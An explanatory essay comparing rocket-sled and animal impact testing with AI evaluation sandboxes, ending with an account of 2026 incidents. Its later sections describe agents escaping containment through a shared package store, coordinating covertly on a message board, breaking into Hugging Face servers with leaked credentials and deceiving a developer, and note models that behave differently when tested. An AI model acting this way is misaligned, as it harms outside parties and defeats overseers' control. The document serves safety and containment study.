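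He supposed that chimpanzees and people had roughly the same tolerance in these two seated positions. Bushnell notes that others disputed this, and that no volunteer would try to settle the matter. In general, researchers could compare the two species directly only at forces that were safe for people, and those forces did not badly hurt chimpanzees either. They therefore could not compare the forces at which serious injury begins, which was the comparison they needed most.

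A human limit based on the hog tests would have been too low, although one based on the chimpanzee tests might have been too high. In two preliminary tests on the Daisy Track, with the force along the spine, hogs had spinal fractures at less than 30 g, but human volunteers in the position used for upward ejection took more than 30 g unharmed. Part of the reason for the difference was that nobody could strap a hog in properly.

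Animal tests could also reveal damage that a living volunteer might not have noticed. Five chimpanzees survived up to 40 g for as long as a minute on a Navy centrifuge, but when the researchers killed and examined them, they found internal injuries. The one that had spent a full minute at 40 g lying flat on its back was apparently little harmed, but the other four, which had been tilted, were more badly injured.

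The choice of steps depended on what the researchers wanted to find. In *Baboon Tolerance to Linear Deceleration (-Gx)*, Clarke, Sprouffske and colleagues (1970) sought the force that would kill half of a group of baboons wearing only a lap belt. If a baboon died, they ran the next test 3 g lower, and if it survived, they ran it 3 g higher. This kept most of their 29 tests close to the lethal level, where each result was most informative. Their estimate was 32 g, give or take 4 g. With volunteers, the steps are meant to avoid that region, so researchers locate the limit somewhat less precisely.

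Clarke and colleagues advised caution in applying their result to people. The baboons probably died because their heads struck the floor of the sled, so the 32 g limit was specific to that belt in that seat. Human cadavers were also imperfect substitutes because, as McKenney points out, they are often diseased and worn out, and cannot tense their muscles before an impact as a living person does.

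Animal tests also held back the next step for volunteers. Stapp wanted to ride at about 1,000 miles per hour to study windblast, but he could make no concrete plan until the preliminary tests were done. His group ran three full tests with chimpanzees on a Navy track at China Lake in California, at around 1,300 miles per hour. In April 1957 the headrest failed, then the helmet, and the animal's neck broke. In June the new restraints held, but the suit tore and the chimpanzee died of burns a day later. In March 1958 a suit made of stronger cloth stayed intact, but the harness failed and that chimpanzee also died.

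Each test dealt with the previous fault and exposed another, much as the brake repairs had at Edwards. Stapp and his colleague John Mosely were somewhat encouraged, because the deaths came from equipment failures that they thought they could correct. But no person had made the supersonic ride by the time Bushnell finished his history, and Stapp's ride on 10 December 1954 remained his last on a rocket sled.

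### Rules written in advance

By the 1980s, the Naval Biodynamics Laboratory in New Orleans was running sled tests under much stricter rules. It wanted data on how the head and neck move in an impact, so it strapped in each volunteer's torso and left the head free. Weiss and Lustick's 1986 *Guidelines for Safe Human Experimental Exposure to Impact Acceleration* set out the laboratory's practice for the committee that protected its human subjects.

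Before any impact, each volunteer nodded, tilted and turned his head as fast as he could while wearing the instruments he would wear on the sled. This showed the range of head movements his own muscles could produce without harming his neck. Most series then started at 3 g, because the head movements at that level fell within that range. A few started at 2 g to check the harness or the instruments.

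From there the Navy researchers raised the force by 1 g at a time. They could use steps of 2 g when repeating an earlier series, but only up to the level that had already proved unstressful. The planned maximum had to be the lowest level that would provide the necessary data, so they had to decide beforehand what they needed to know, whereas Stapp had kept going at Edwards until the sled could do little more.

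Staff watched the volunteer's heart trace and other measurements during the tests, and could stop a series before it reached the planned maximum if these gave them reason to. Weiss and Lustick also wrote down which injuries were acceptable. These included muscle soreness, bruises from the straps, a short headache and even a brief, mild concussion of the kind athletes get, but not a broken bone, a slipped disc, a torn ligament or any lasting loss of function.

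They list seven factors that affect how severe an impact is. Five correspond closely to McKenney's, although they treat posture and restraint as one factor. The other two are how quickly the force falls away and how tight the straps are before the impact. They recommended these limits for volunteers whose head and neck are unrestrained.

| Direction of the push | Peak | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| From the front, as in a forward-facing stop | 15.6 g | 0.100 s |
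| From behind | 6 g | 0.100 s |
| Sideways | 7.2 g | 0.080 s |
| Sideways, shorter | 11.3 g | 0.028 s |
| Upwards, as in an ejection | 12.5 g | 0.090 s |
| Downwards | 8 g | 0.080 s |
| Downwards, shorter | 9 g | 0.020 s |
| Diagonal, from front and side | 10 g | 0.100 s |
| Diagonal, shorter | 13 g | 0.027 s |

The 6 g limit for a push from behind is much lower than the 40 g that Beeding's sled reached with the force in the same direction, because the limit applies when the head is unsupported. Without support, the push whips the head backwards, and Weiss and Lustick cite research suggesting that people would not willingly take more than about 6 g in that way.

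Volunteers at the laboratory had already been exposed to forces at least as high as these limits, except for pushes from behind and downward pushes. Weiss and Lustick report no injuries at those levels, evidently meaning none of the kind they had ruled out. One volunteer had a sore neck for two weeks after a diagonal impact. Another had pain in his left arm from stretched nerves. After an upward impact, a third had a run of irregular heartbeats of a kind that can precede a dangerous heart rhythm. All of them recovered. The laboratory removed the men with the sore neck and the irregular heartbeat from the programme, along with one who had pain in the base of his pelvis. It also called volunteers back for another medical examination after three years.

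Some of the worst incidents were unrelated to the force of the impact. Several volunteers fainted before or after a run because of the tight harness and the stress. One man's heart stopped for eight or nine seconds before the sled fired, but the staff aborted the run and he recovered. Fainting was no more common at high forces than at low ones, so raising the force in small steps did not protect against it. It helped to have staff present who were ready to cancel the run and treat the volunteer.

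There were also few volunteers. Seventeen men had ridden at 15.6 g from the front in one of the hardest test conditions. If the risk of serious injury had been one in six, all seventeen would still have escaped it about one time in 22. Only three had taken the hardest of the longer diagonal impacts, at 11.4 g. Even if the risk had been one in two, all three would have escaped serious injury one time in eight. The case for these limits therefore also rested on other evidence, including accident records, earlier human tests and the knowledge that the steps just below had caused no serious harm.

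Stapp's ride at more than 40 g suggested to Weiss and Lustick that a limit of about 15 g from the front was "extremely conservative". But results scaled up from monkeys implied that the head movements in a 15 g run would cause concussion half the time. The volunteers had headaches, but their rate of injury was far lower than that, so the scaling was probably too pessimistic. The laboratory still decided to stay at 15 g until its own tests on rhesus monkeys gave convincing evidence that higher levels were safe.

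Hearon and colleagues had pointed out that volunteers reached 45 g on rocket sleds but only 15 or 16 g on machines that push a sled from rest, and they treated this as a sign that preload raises tolerance. But the 15 g figure came at least partly from the researchers' decision to stop there, and nobody had found that people could take no more. The matched tests by Hearon and colleagues are therefore much better evidence for their conclusion.

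## From the track to the aircraft: what sled results predicted and what they missed

Aircraft designers needed to know what would happen to a pilot in a crash or an ejection. They could learn this from sled results only if conditions on the track were close enough to those in the air.

Sled runs could be compared fairly directly to crashes, because a sled's brake and a crumpling aircraft both stop the seat, and the harness then stops the person in it. According to Bushnell, the Edwards runs suggested that a properly positioned and secured body could endure any crash that the aircraft survived.

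Ejections were harder to reproduce because Stapp stayed on the sled during each run. A pilot ejecting at supersonic speed and high altitude also meets much thinner air than a sled rider, and is moving faster than any volunteer had on the ground. Stapp compared the windblast in the two cases by air pressure.

### Matching the windblast

On the December 1954 run, Stapp reached 937 feet per second at an elevation of 4,100 feet. Bushnell gives the windblast as 1,107 pounds per square foot and equates it with flying at Mach 1.6, or 1.6 times the speed of sound, at 40,000 feet. A pilot at that altitude has to fly much faster to feel the same push because the air is only about a quarter as dense as at sea level.

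Standard formulas for impact pressure confirm this. Impact pressure is the extra pressure that builds up where moving air comes to rest against a surface, such as the middle of a pilot's chest. Below the speed of sound it is:

q = p × [(1 + 0.2M²)^3.5 − 1]

In this formula, p is the pressure of the surrounding air and M is the Mach number. In a standard atmosphere at 4,100 feet, p is 1,821 pounds per square foot and sound travels at about 1,101 feet per second. Stapp's Mach number was therefore 0.85, which Bushnell gives as 0.9. The part in square brackets is 0.606, so the impact pressure is 1,104 pounds per square foot.

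Above Mach 1, a shock wave forms in front of the body. Air that crosses the shock slows abruptly and loses some of the pressure it could otherwise have exerted, so the formula changes:

q = p × [(1.2M²)^3.5 × (6 ÷ (7M² − 1))^2.5 − 1]

At 40,000 feet, p is only 392 pounds per square foot. At Mach 1.6, the part in square brackets is 2.80, so the impact pressure is 1,099 pounds per square foot, within 1 per cent of the figure for Stapp's run. Without the correction for the shock wave, the result would be 1,273 pounds per square foot.

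The match applies only to the peak pressure. A pilot at Mach 1.6 and 40,000 feet is moving at about 1,550 feet per second, so he has far more speed to lose than Stapp did. He also meets the wind almost at once, whereas the wind on Stapp built up over the five seconds that the rockets burned (Hall, 2017, *Early Human Factors Studies for Spaceflight at the Aeromedical Field Laboratory*). The doors on the August 1954 run had exposed Stapp to the wind suddenly, but at only about 780 pounds per square foot, so he never experienced the full pressure and the sudden onset together.

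Engineers often use a different measure, dynamic pressure, which is half the air's density times the square of the speed. The drag on a body is the dynamic pressure times the body's frontal area and a coefficient that depends on its shape and Mach number. The dynamic pressure on Stapp was about 924 pounds per square foot, compared with 702 at Mach 1.6 and 40,000 feet. By this measure, the Air Force could have claimed that the same run matched about Mach 1.8 at that altitude, so impact pressure was the more cautious choice.

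### George Smith's ejection

On 26 February 1955, eleven weeks after Stapp's ride, test pilot George Smith had to eject from an F-100 fighter at Mach 1.05 and 6,500 feet. Time reports that the controls had frozen at about 37,000 feet and the aircraft had gone into an almost vertical dive. Bushnell calls Smith the first person definitely known to have survived a supersonic escape.

Bushnell estimates the windblast on Smith at 1,280 pounds per square foot, 16 per cent above Stapp's 1,107, but the two figures appear to measure different things. Smith's matches the dynamic pressure at his speed and height, while Stapp's matches impact pressure. White Eagle Aerospace's *Supersonic Nightmare* gives a similar figure for Smith, 1,240, and explicitly calls it dynamic pressure. The standard formulas for these pressures allow a fairer comparison.

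| | Mach number | Dynamic pressure (pounds per square foot) | Impact pressure (pounds per square foot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapp, December 1954 | 0.85 | 924 | 1,104 |
| Aircraft at 40,000 feet | 1.6 | 702 | 1,099 |
| Smith, February 1955 | 1.05 | 1,284 | 1,678 |

Smith's windblast was therefore 39 per cent stronger than Stapp's by dynamic pressure, or 52 per cent stronger by impact pressure.

But his deceleration was much shorter than Stapp's. Time reports that the wind hit him with a force of 8,000 pounds and slowed him at 40 g. Drag is roughly proportional to the square of speed, so his deceleration would have dropped below 25 g after about a quarter of a second. Stapp had averaged more than 25 g for 1.1 seconds. This supports the Aeromedical Field Laboratory's claim that Stapp's ride "exceeded any predicted g time pattern for high speed aircraft ejection".

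Stapp's ride indicated that Smith's deceleration was survivable, and Smith did survive. But his injuries were much worse than those of Stapp, whose sight returned within minutes. Smith was unconscious for six days and blind in both eyes when he woke, according to Swopes (2019), in *Today in History, February 26, 1955*. He had four operations and spent seven months in hospital before he recovered and returned to flying.

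Bushnell attributes the injuries to deceleration and rotation, made worse by poor body position and an inadequate harness, and sees no sign that windblast itself caused them. White Eagle Aerospace adds that Smith had no time to put his head against the headrest or his feet in the stirrups. His arms and legs must have flailed "like propeller blades", in Time's words, and he lost his helmet, shoes and gloves. Windblast is hard to separate from poor restraint here, because the wind makes loose limbs flail. Swopes says the windblast also knocked him unconscious.

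Later animal tests give Bushnell's view some support. From May 1955 to March 1956, Stapp's group used a lighter sled at Holloman to expose chimpanzees to windblast of well over 2,000 pounds per square foot. Most of the injuries were minor, and they varied with the harness and protective clothing. A well-secured pilot might have been hurt much less by the windblast Smith experienced, but these tests could not show which force had injured Smith.

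### What designers changed

The clearest changes were to seats and harnesses. Spark reports that the Edwards tests led to a standard strength of 32 g for aircraft seats. At 32 g, a seat must hold a 200-pound pilot against 6,400 pounds of force, compared with 3,600 pounds at the old limit of 18 g. Stapp had survived 46 g, so a seat built to the new standard could still fail at a force the pilot might withstand.

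Stapp also developed a new regulation harness for pilots, restraints for passengers and a sideways harness for paratroopers. Because riders facing backwards had tolerated higher forces, the military ordered rear-facing seats for all its new transport aircraft.

An ejection seat needs a powerful upward thrust to clear the high tail of a jet, but designers had believed that anything above 24 g along the spine threatened injury. Volunteers on the Daisy Track then took slightly more than 30 g in that direction without lasting harm. Bushnell writes that designers now appeared to have "a little more leeway".

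The sled tests had less influence on whether a fast aircraft should have an open seat or an enclosed capsule. Under the 1953 test directive, the measured limits were supposed to determine this choice. But in July 1956, before the windblast tests were finished, the Air Force revised its designers' handbook to recommend capsules for aircraft that could exceed 600 knots equivalent airspeed or 50,000 feet. Equivalent airspeed is the speed that would produce the same dynamic pressure at sea level. At 600 knots, that pressure is about 1,220 pounds per square foot, slightly less than Smith had experienced.

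Stapp thought the decision was premature. He argued that a capsule solved only the problem of windblast, leaving designers to deal with tumbling and deceleration, and that it would cost at least five times as much as an improved seat. He also pointed out that the one Air Force pilot who had tried to escape in a capsule, from the X-2 rocket plane, had failed because the capsule's main parachute did not open.

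Supporters of capsules doubted that pilots in a real emergency could tolerate the forces Stapp had withstood, because the protective harness he needed would not always be practical in service. Smith's injuries suggest they had a point. But manufacturers kept fitting open seats to supersonic aircraft, mainly because no capsule was ready.

### What the track left out

The sled tests covered only short exposures. In human runs at Edwards, braking lasted less than half a second, and Hall notes that forces above 30 g on the Daisy Track lasted a tenth of a second or less. Even Stapp's longest hard stop was too short to show what would happen to a pilot who slowed for several seconds in thin air.

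Most runs also applied force mainly in one direction, whereas an ejection combines forces from several. The spinning seat at Holloman had added tumbling, but only about a fixed axle. In the spring of 1955 the Holloman crew combined vertical and horizontal deceleration by mounting a seat that dropped during the run, but they did this to study aircraft crashes rather than ejections.

Some dangers came from parts of the aircraft that were not on the track. In October 1954, Stapp went to California to perform an autopsy on a Northrop test pilot, believed to be the first person to eject at supersonic speed. He looked for major injuries from windblast, tumbling and deceleration and found none. He concluded that the aircraft's tail had struck and killed the pilot. The forces Stapp studied had apparently been survivable in this case, but the sled had no tail, so its tests could not show whether an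 ejecting pilot would clear one.

Flight tests could include more of these dangers, but they were not always more informative. In Project Whoosh, Air Force researchers ejected anaesthetised chimpanzees from a missile that a B-29 bomber had carried into the air. They made four supersonic ejections between January 1954 and April 1956, at Mach 1.1 to 1.5, and every animal died. Faults in the seats or parachutes caused the deaths and hid any effects of windblast, tumbling and deceleration.

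The work then moved to Hurricane Mesa in Utah, where a sled track ended at the edge of a cliff. Researchers could fire a seat from a moving sled and let it descend by parachute to the canyon floor 1,500 feet below. This let them test the whole escape with equipment that was easier to control than an aircraft. In the autumn of 1956 they ejected five chimpanzees at about the speed of sound and recovered three uninjured.

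### The T-7A escape system

Engineers still test ejection seats on rocket sleds, now with dummies. They recently tested the seats for the T-7A Red Hawk, a two-seat training jet that Boeing is building to replace the Air Force's 60-year-old T-38.

Boeing's *Eject, Eject* (2023) describes a run at Holloman in which rockets took the sled to 200 knots at about 7 g. Less than three seconds in, an explosive cord broke the canopy, and both dummies were clear of the cockpit within another second. A test like this checks the canopy, the seats and the timing between them, as well as the forces on the occupants.

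The seat has to work for pilots who weigh between 103 and 245 pounds, and the same thrust accelerates a light pilot more than a heavy one. An Air Force engineer said in Defense Daily's *USAF Tests ACES 5 Ejection Seat Drogue Parachute Upgrade for T-7A* that nobody had used this configuration for the full range of body sizes before. Earlier tests had found serious risks for smaller and lighter pilots, and in ejections below 250 knots, according to TWZ's *New Details About T-7A Red Hawk Jet Trainer Ejection System Woes Emerge*. One series of sled tests on the seat took 17 months, which Aviation Week's *Fast-Tracked U.S. Air Force T-7A Slowed By Ejection Seat Issues* calls unexpectedly long.

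The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, describes a June 2024 high-speed sled test in its fiscal year 2024 report, *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*. The seat went through its steps in the right order, but a hose interfered with a switch and could have put the seat in the wrong ejection mode. The redesigned system for breaking the canopy also did not work properly. Knowing how much force a pilot could tolerate would not have revealed either fault.

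The T-7A's original escape system did not meet the Air Force's minimum safety requirements. The sled results held up certification but did not ground the test aircraft, which flew under a formal "high-risk acceptance". The Aviationist's *T-7A Red Hawk Ejection System Clears High-Speed Test, Addressing Earlier Safety Deficiencies* (2025) reports that problems with the escape system helped delay the aircraft's initial operational capability from 2024 to at least 2027.

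Qualification tests of the current design began in April 2025 with a simulated ejection at 450 knots. The test met all its objectives with both a lighter and a heavier dummy, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *T-7A Red Hawk Completes Successful Escape System Sled Test*. A second test followed in August. DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)* for fiscal year 2025 states that the system must pass five such tests under varied conditions before the Air Force can certify it.

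The Air Force started production of the T-7A before testing was finished. It approved a contract for the first 14 aircraft on 23 April 2026 (Military Times, *Air Force clears T-7A Red Hawk for low-rate production*, 2026). To limit the risk of this overlap, the programme office will seek separate approval for each of the first three production lots (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C*).

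*US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the final sled test, a simulated ejection at 550 knots, took place at Holloman that autumn. That speed is about 928 feet per second, almost the same as Stapp's in December 1954. *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) reports that in mid-November the aircraft had not yet formally entered service, but could do so in 2027.

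### Why sled results could apply to aircraft

The same physics acts on the track and in the air. If two seats slow in the same way, with the same rider and harness, the straps carry the same load whether the cause is a water brake or wind drag. Researchers could therefore work out which conditions mattered, match some of them on the ground, and identify those they had not matched. They could often add a missing condition to a later test, as they did when they fired seats from the sled at Hurricane Mesa.

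The human body also doesn't hide its weaknesses during a test, whereas an AI model may recognise an evaluation and act differently in it. Volunteers did have some advantages over pilots in an emergency, because they knew when the sled would fire, could brace themselves, and had a crew to tighten their straps. But researchers could measure or remove these physical differences, for example by leaving a strap loose on a dummy and seeing how far its arm moved.

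## How an AI sandbox confines a test

The rails, the brakes and the empty desert kept a failed sled run away from other people. An AI agent works on computers that are normally connected to other computers, so testers have to create that separation with software and settings.

### One run from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, publishes free software called Inspect for running evaluations. The Inspect guide includes a short example of a capture-the-flag test, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a harder version. The flag is on another machine on the network, and the agent has to break into that machine by any method it can find.

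An Inspect evaluation has three main parts, which UK AISI calls the dataset, the solver and the scorer. In the capture-the-flag example, the dataset pairs each task with its flag. The solver gives the model its instructions, a command line and a to-do list, and allows up to three attempts. The scorer passes the run if the flag appears in the model's answer.

Before each run, Inspect sets up a separate temporary computer for the agent, so agents cannot interfere with one another's files. Testers can limit this computer to, say, one processor and half a gigabyte of memory. An example in UK AISI's *Sandboxing* adds another temporary computer, named "victim", for the agent to attack.

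The model stays outside the sandbox and produces only text. When it asks to run a command, Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this separation as a security feature, because nothing happens in the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. But the sandbox confines only the commands that go through it. Some models have a web search tool that runs on the model provider's servers, where the sandbox's network rules do not apply. *Isolation Levels*, a guide from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, advises testers to treat such a tool as network access and usually to leave it off in high-risk tests.

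The victim computer is a stand-in for a real company's server, and testers often build much larger ones. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes cyber ranges, simulated networks that mimic real systems. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the agent plays an employee of a made-up company and attacks its internal systems. For an agent that deals with people, such as the bookshop agent, another AI model can play a customer who demands a refund that the shop's rules forbid. If the agent gives in, nobody loses any money. Unlike a crash dummy, these stand-ins can be mistaken for the real thing. In one of Anthropic's tests, the made-up company shared its name with a real one.

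During the run, Inspect keeps detailed logs, which UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* lists among Inspect's main functions. Testers need the logs to interpret the score because the scorer in the example looks only for the flag. An agent that found the flag on a web page would pass, even if it never broke into the victim computer. When the run ends, Inspect deletes the temporary computers and their network unless the researcher chooses to keep them for inspection.

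### Containers and virtual machines

The temporary computer is usually a container or a virtual machine. They differ mainly in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls everything that runs on it. A container has its own files and programs but shares the kernel of the machine that hosts it, often with many other containers. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An agent that took over the kernel beneath a container would already control the host, while an agent that took over a virtual machine's kernel would still need to get through the software that runs the virtual machine.

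UK AISI warns that a capable model may gain administrator rights inside its container, and offers virtual machines as stronger isolation for high-risk evaluations. But agents in METR's hardened systems cannot use a GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI models, so a test that needs one has to run in an ordinary container, even if the rest of the setup is strict.

A virtual machine protects only the host. UK AISI distinguishes host isolation from limits on the agent's tools and limits on its network access. An agent with open internet access could attack a stranger's website without leaving its virtual machine.

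One missing line in a configuration file can connect an agent to the internet. Inspect turns the network off when it writes a container's configuration, but a researcher's own configuration replaces Inspect's completely. Docker, the underlying container software, then allows outgoing internet access unless the researcher's file forbids it. METR's strict level, by contrast, does not start a test if it cannot apply one of its controls, or if the task requires internet access that the testers have not allowed. Similarly, the catch on the Daisy Track's air gun kept the gun from firing if the power failed.

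### Why testers switch off safeguards

Public versions of frontier models usually have classifiers, programs that look for signs of misuse and block it. OpenAI switches them off when it runs ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software, because blocked attempts would hide what the model can do. OpenAI needs to know the most a model can do, both because it uses the result to design the public safeguards and because those safeguards may fail, for example if users find a way around them.

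Testers may leave some protections in place. The models in Anthropic's tests had no classifiers or misuse monitoring, but they kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

Removing safeguards that prevent misuse can also make accidents more likely. After agents escaped from its sandbox in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software of a public product could cut that rate by more than a factor of 100. A model may therefore be unusually likely to misuse its abilities in the setting that best reveals them. Anthropic writes that testing without the public safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

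In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that covers tests of this kind. The directorate warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards, and tells them to test their emergency shutdown procedures.

### What a useful test needs from outside

The safest sandbox would have no outside connections, but many useful tests would not work in it. Suppose the bookshop agent needs a software package to read the shop's database. If it cannot download the package, it may fail at a repair it could easily make in real use, and the testers will underestimate the agent's ability.

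Testers could install packages in advance, and Inspect can run this way on a machine with no outside connection. But then they have to predict what the agent will need, which UK AISI says is hard. They could also allow access to only certain websites. At METR's strict level, the agent can reach a listed site only by its exact name and through the two standard web ports. This greatly limits the agent's outside access, but the agent still exchanges data with a computer the testers do not control.

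UK AISI allowed internet access in its cyber tests because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. In July 2026, agents used the connection to target real people. UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

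UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and was not ready to resume most testing until around the start of October. By then it had tightened its internet controls, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations.

### OpenAI's environment before July 2026

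OpenAI's August 2026 report describes a system meant to give agents what they needed without connecting them directly to the internet. The system created a separate container for each run, in both training and evaluations. The agent could have a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, so an agent that took over its container would still be subject to the network rules.

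The containers installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own machines, so they did not have to contact public sites. This also made installation more reliable. OpenAI could provide filtered access to web pages through WebCache, which applied centrally set rules. These controls were meant to prevent unauthorised traffic, block prohibited destinations and show which model had done what.

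The rules varied by workload. Some tasks were supposed to run with no internet or tools, while others had limited use of the browser or the package store. This was sensible, because a test of mental arithmetic doesn't require a browser, but it meant that how well each task was confined depended on someone choosing the right settings for its workload.

The package store had a more serious weakness. To fetch new packages, it needed the outside connection that OpenAI had denied to the containers, and in July 2026 it became the agents' main route to the internet. The containers were separate and temporary, but the store outlasted them and many workloads used it with the same login, so a file that one agent managed to write there could remain for others to find. ASD's guidance recommends short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

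OpenAI says the design balanced security and usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. UK AISI described a similar view in August 2025, when its main concern was that agents might damage infrastructure by accident. A package store is a reasonable precaution against an agent that makes mistakes, but a much weaker one against an agent that searches the store itself for flaws. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment and now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls.

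### The sandbox and the track

A sled's energy limited how far it could travel. Testers can similarly limit a sandbox's processors, memory and data. METR shuts down one type of virtual machine if it moves more than about 8 gigabytes in and out. That would interrupt an agent copying a huge database, but it would not stop one from sending out a stolen password, which takes up only a few dozen bytes, or a command to delete the database, which may be just as short. The possible harm depends mainly on what the agent can reach, so testers cannot calculate it from the size of the sandbox. They have to list every connection and know what is at the other end, and their list will not include undiscovered flaws. METR also points out that isolation limits where an agent can go but not what it does there, and recommends that a person review the agent's actions as they happen during high-risk runs.

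In some ways a sandbox is easier to instrument than a sled, because each command passes through Inspect as text. But one command can start a script that takes thousands of actions, and the log may not list them separately. By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes also keep only the last 10 megabytes of a very long output, and still report that the command succeeded.

Like sled crews, AI testers need records from more than one place. UK AISI's security team discovered its July incident through unusual network traffic, before anyone had reviewed the agent's log. METR's most closely monitored virtual machines record every program before it starts, which slows them down. In one measurement, a simple loop started about 35 programs a second when each had to wait to be recorded, compared with about 410 without the wait.

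A sled run ended before anyone could intervene, but an AI agent may work for hours, so staff can stop it if they notice a problem. UK AISI's staff ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents had begun to exceed their task three days earlier. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

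Even at 35 programs a second, a script could start 126,000 programs in an hour, and deleting the sandbox afterwards would not recall anything the script had already sent out. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded to an alert. This would be closer to the sled's water brake, which needed no decision from anyone.

An AI sandbox also allows many more runs than a sled track. The Daisy Track crew could make eight or ten runs a day, one at a time. By default, Inspect runs up to two containers per processor at once, so a machine with 64 processors could run 128. One attempt at each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks would be more than twice the 390 runs that the Daisy Track had completed by October 1958.

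Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests. One person spending ten minutes on each log would need about 13 working years to read them all, so software has to do much of the checking. Agents gained access to real organisations' systems in six of the runs, or about one in 23,500. A fault that rare would have had about a one in 60 chance of appearing in 390 sled runs, but a developer that tests on Anthropic's scale should expect to see it several times.

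Simultaneous runs may also share faults. A weak bolt on a sled endangered one run, and the crew could replace it before the next. Every agent that uses a shared package store can exploit a flaw in it, and all of them can keep working until someone stops them. OpenAI is therefore developing a tool to halt all runs of a particular evaluation or type of agent at once.

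## When the system under test can act through networks

In 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of real companies and tried to deceive a real software developer. At OpenAI, the agents got through a barrier meant to contain them. In evaluations that an outside company, Irregular, built for Anthropic and other developers, such a barrier was missing by mistake. UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. A stronger sandbox would have helped at OpenAI but not at UK AISI, where no agent tried to break out.

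### How OpenAI's agents got out

The behaviour first appeared in training. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive but had no internet connection, which made the task unintentionally impossible. The agent tried and failed to make the package store fetch the documents, but it left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file used the store to ask for it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. They were now using the store as a message board, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately.

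| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | Around this time, a team noticed some of the activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store during ExploitGym | Investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found the compromise and took the store offline |
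| 7 July | Began new ExploitGym runs | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response until 19 July |
| 19–20 July | Took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers | Investigated an alert, stopped the runs and made the link to Hugging Face |

The alert on 27 June concerned a scan of the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but agents in a hacking test are expected to scan networks, so the activity may have looked fairly normal.

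On 5 July, after the store had failed under the load, investigators found that agents had taken it over. Staff rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. The leaders treated the incident as a compromised piece of software, and testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC), agents were back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

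The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for 14 of its users' accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or roughly one every 12 seconds, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

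Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack only on 20 July, when staff investigating the new alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

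Before OpenAI's agents left their sandbox, Anthropic had instructed Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from one as a safety test. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported in April that the model had reached the internet, contacted a researcher and published details of what it had done. Even in this planned test, the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email.

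### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts and messages. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The earliest runs in their data began around 9 p.m. on 7 July, so the rebuilt barrier may have held for only about three hours.

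Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual cyber safeguards.

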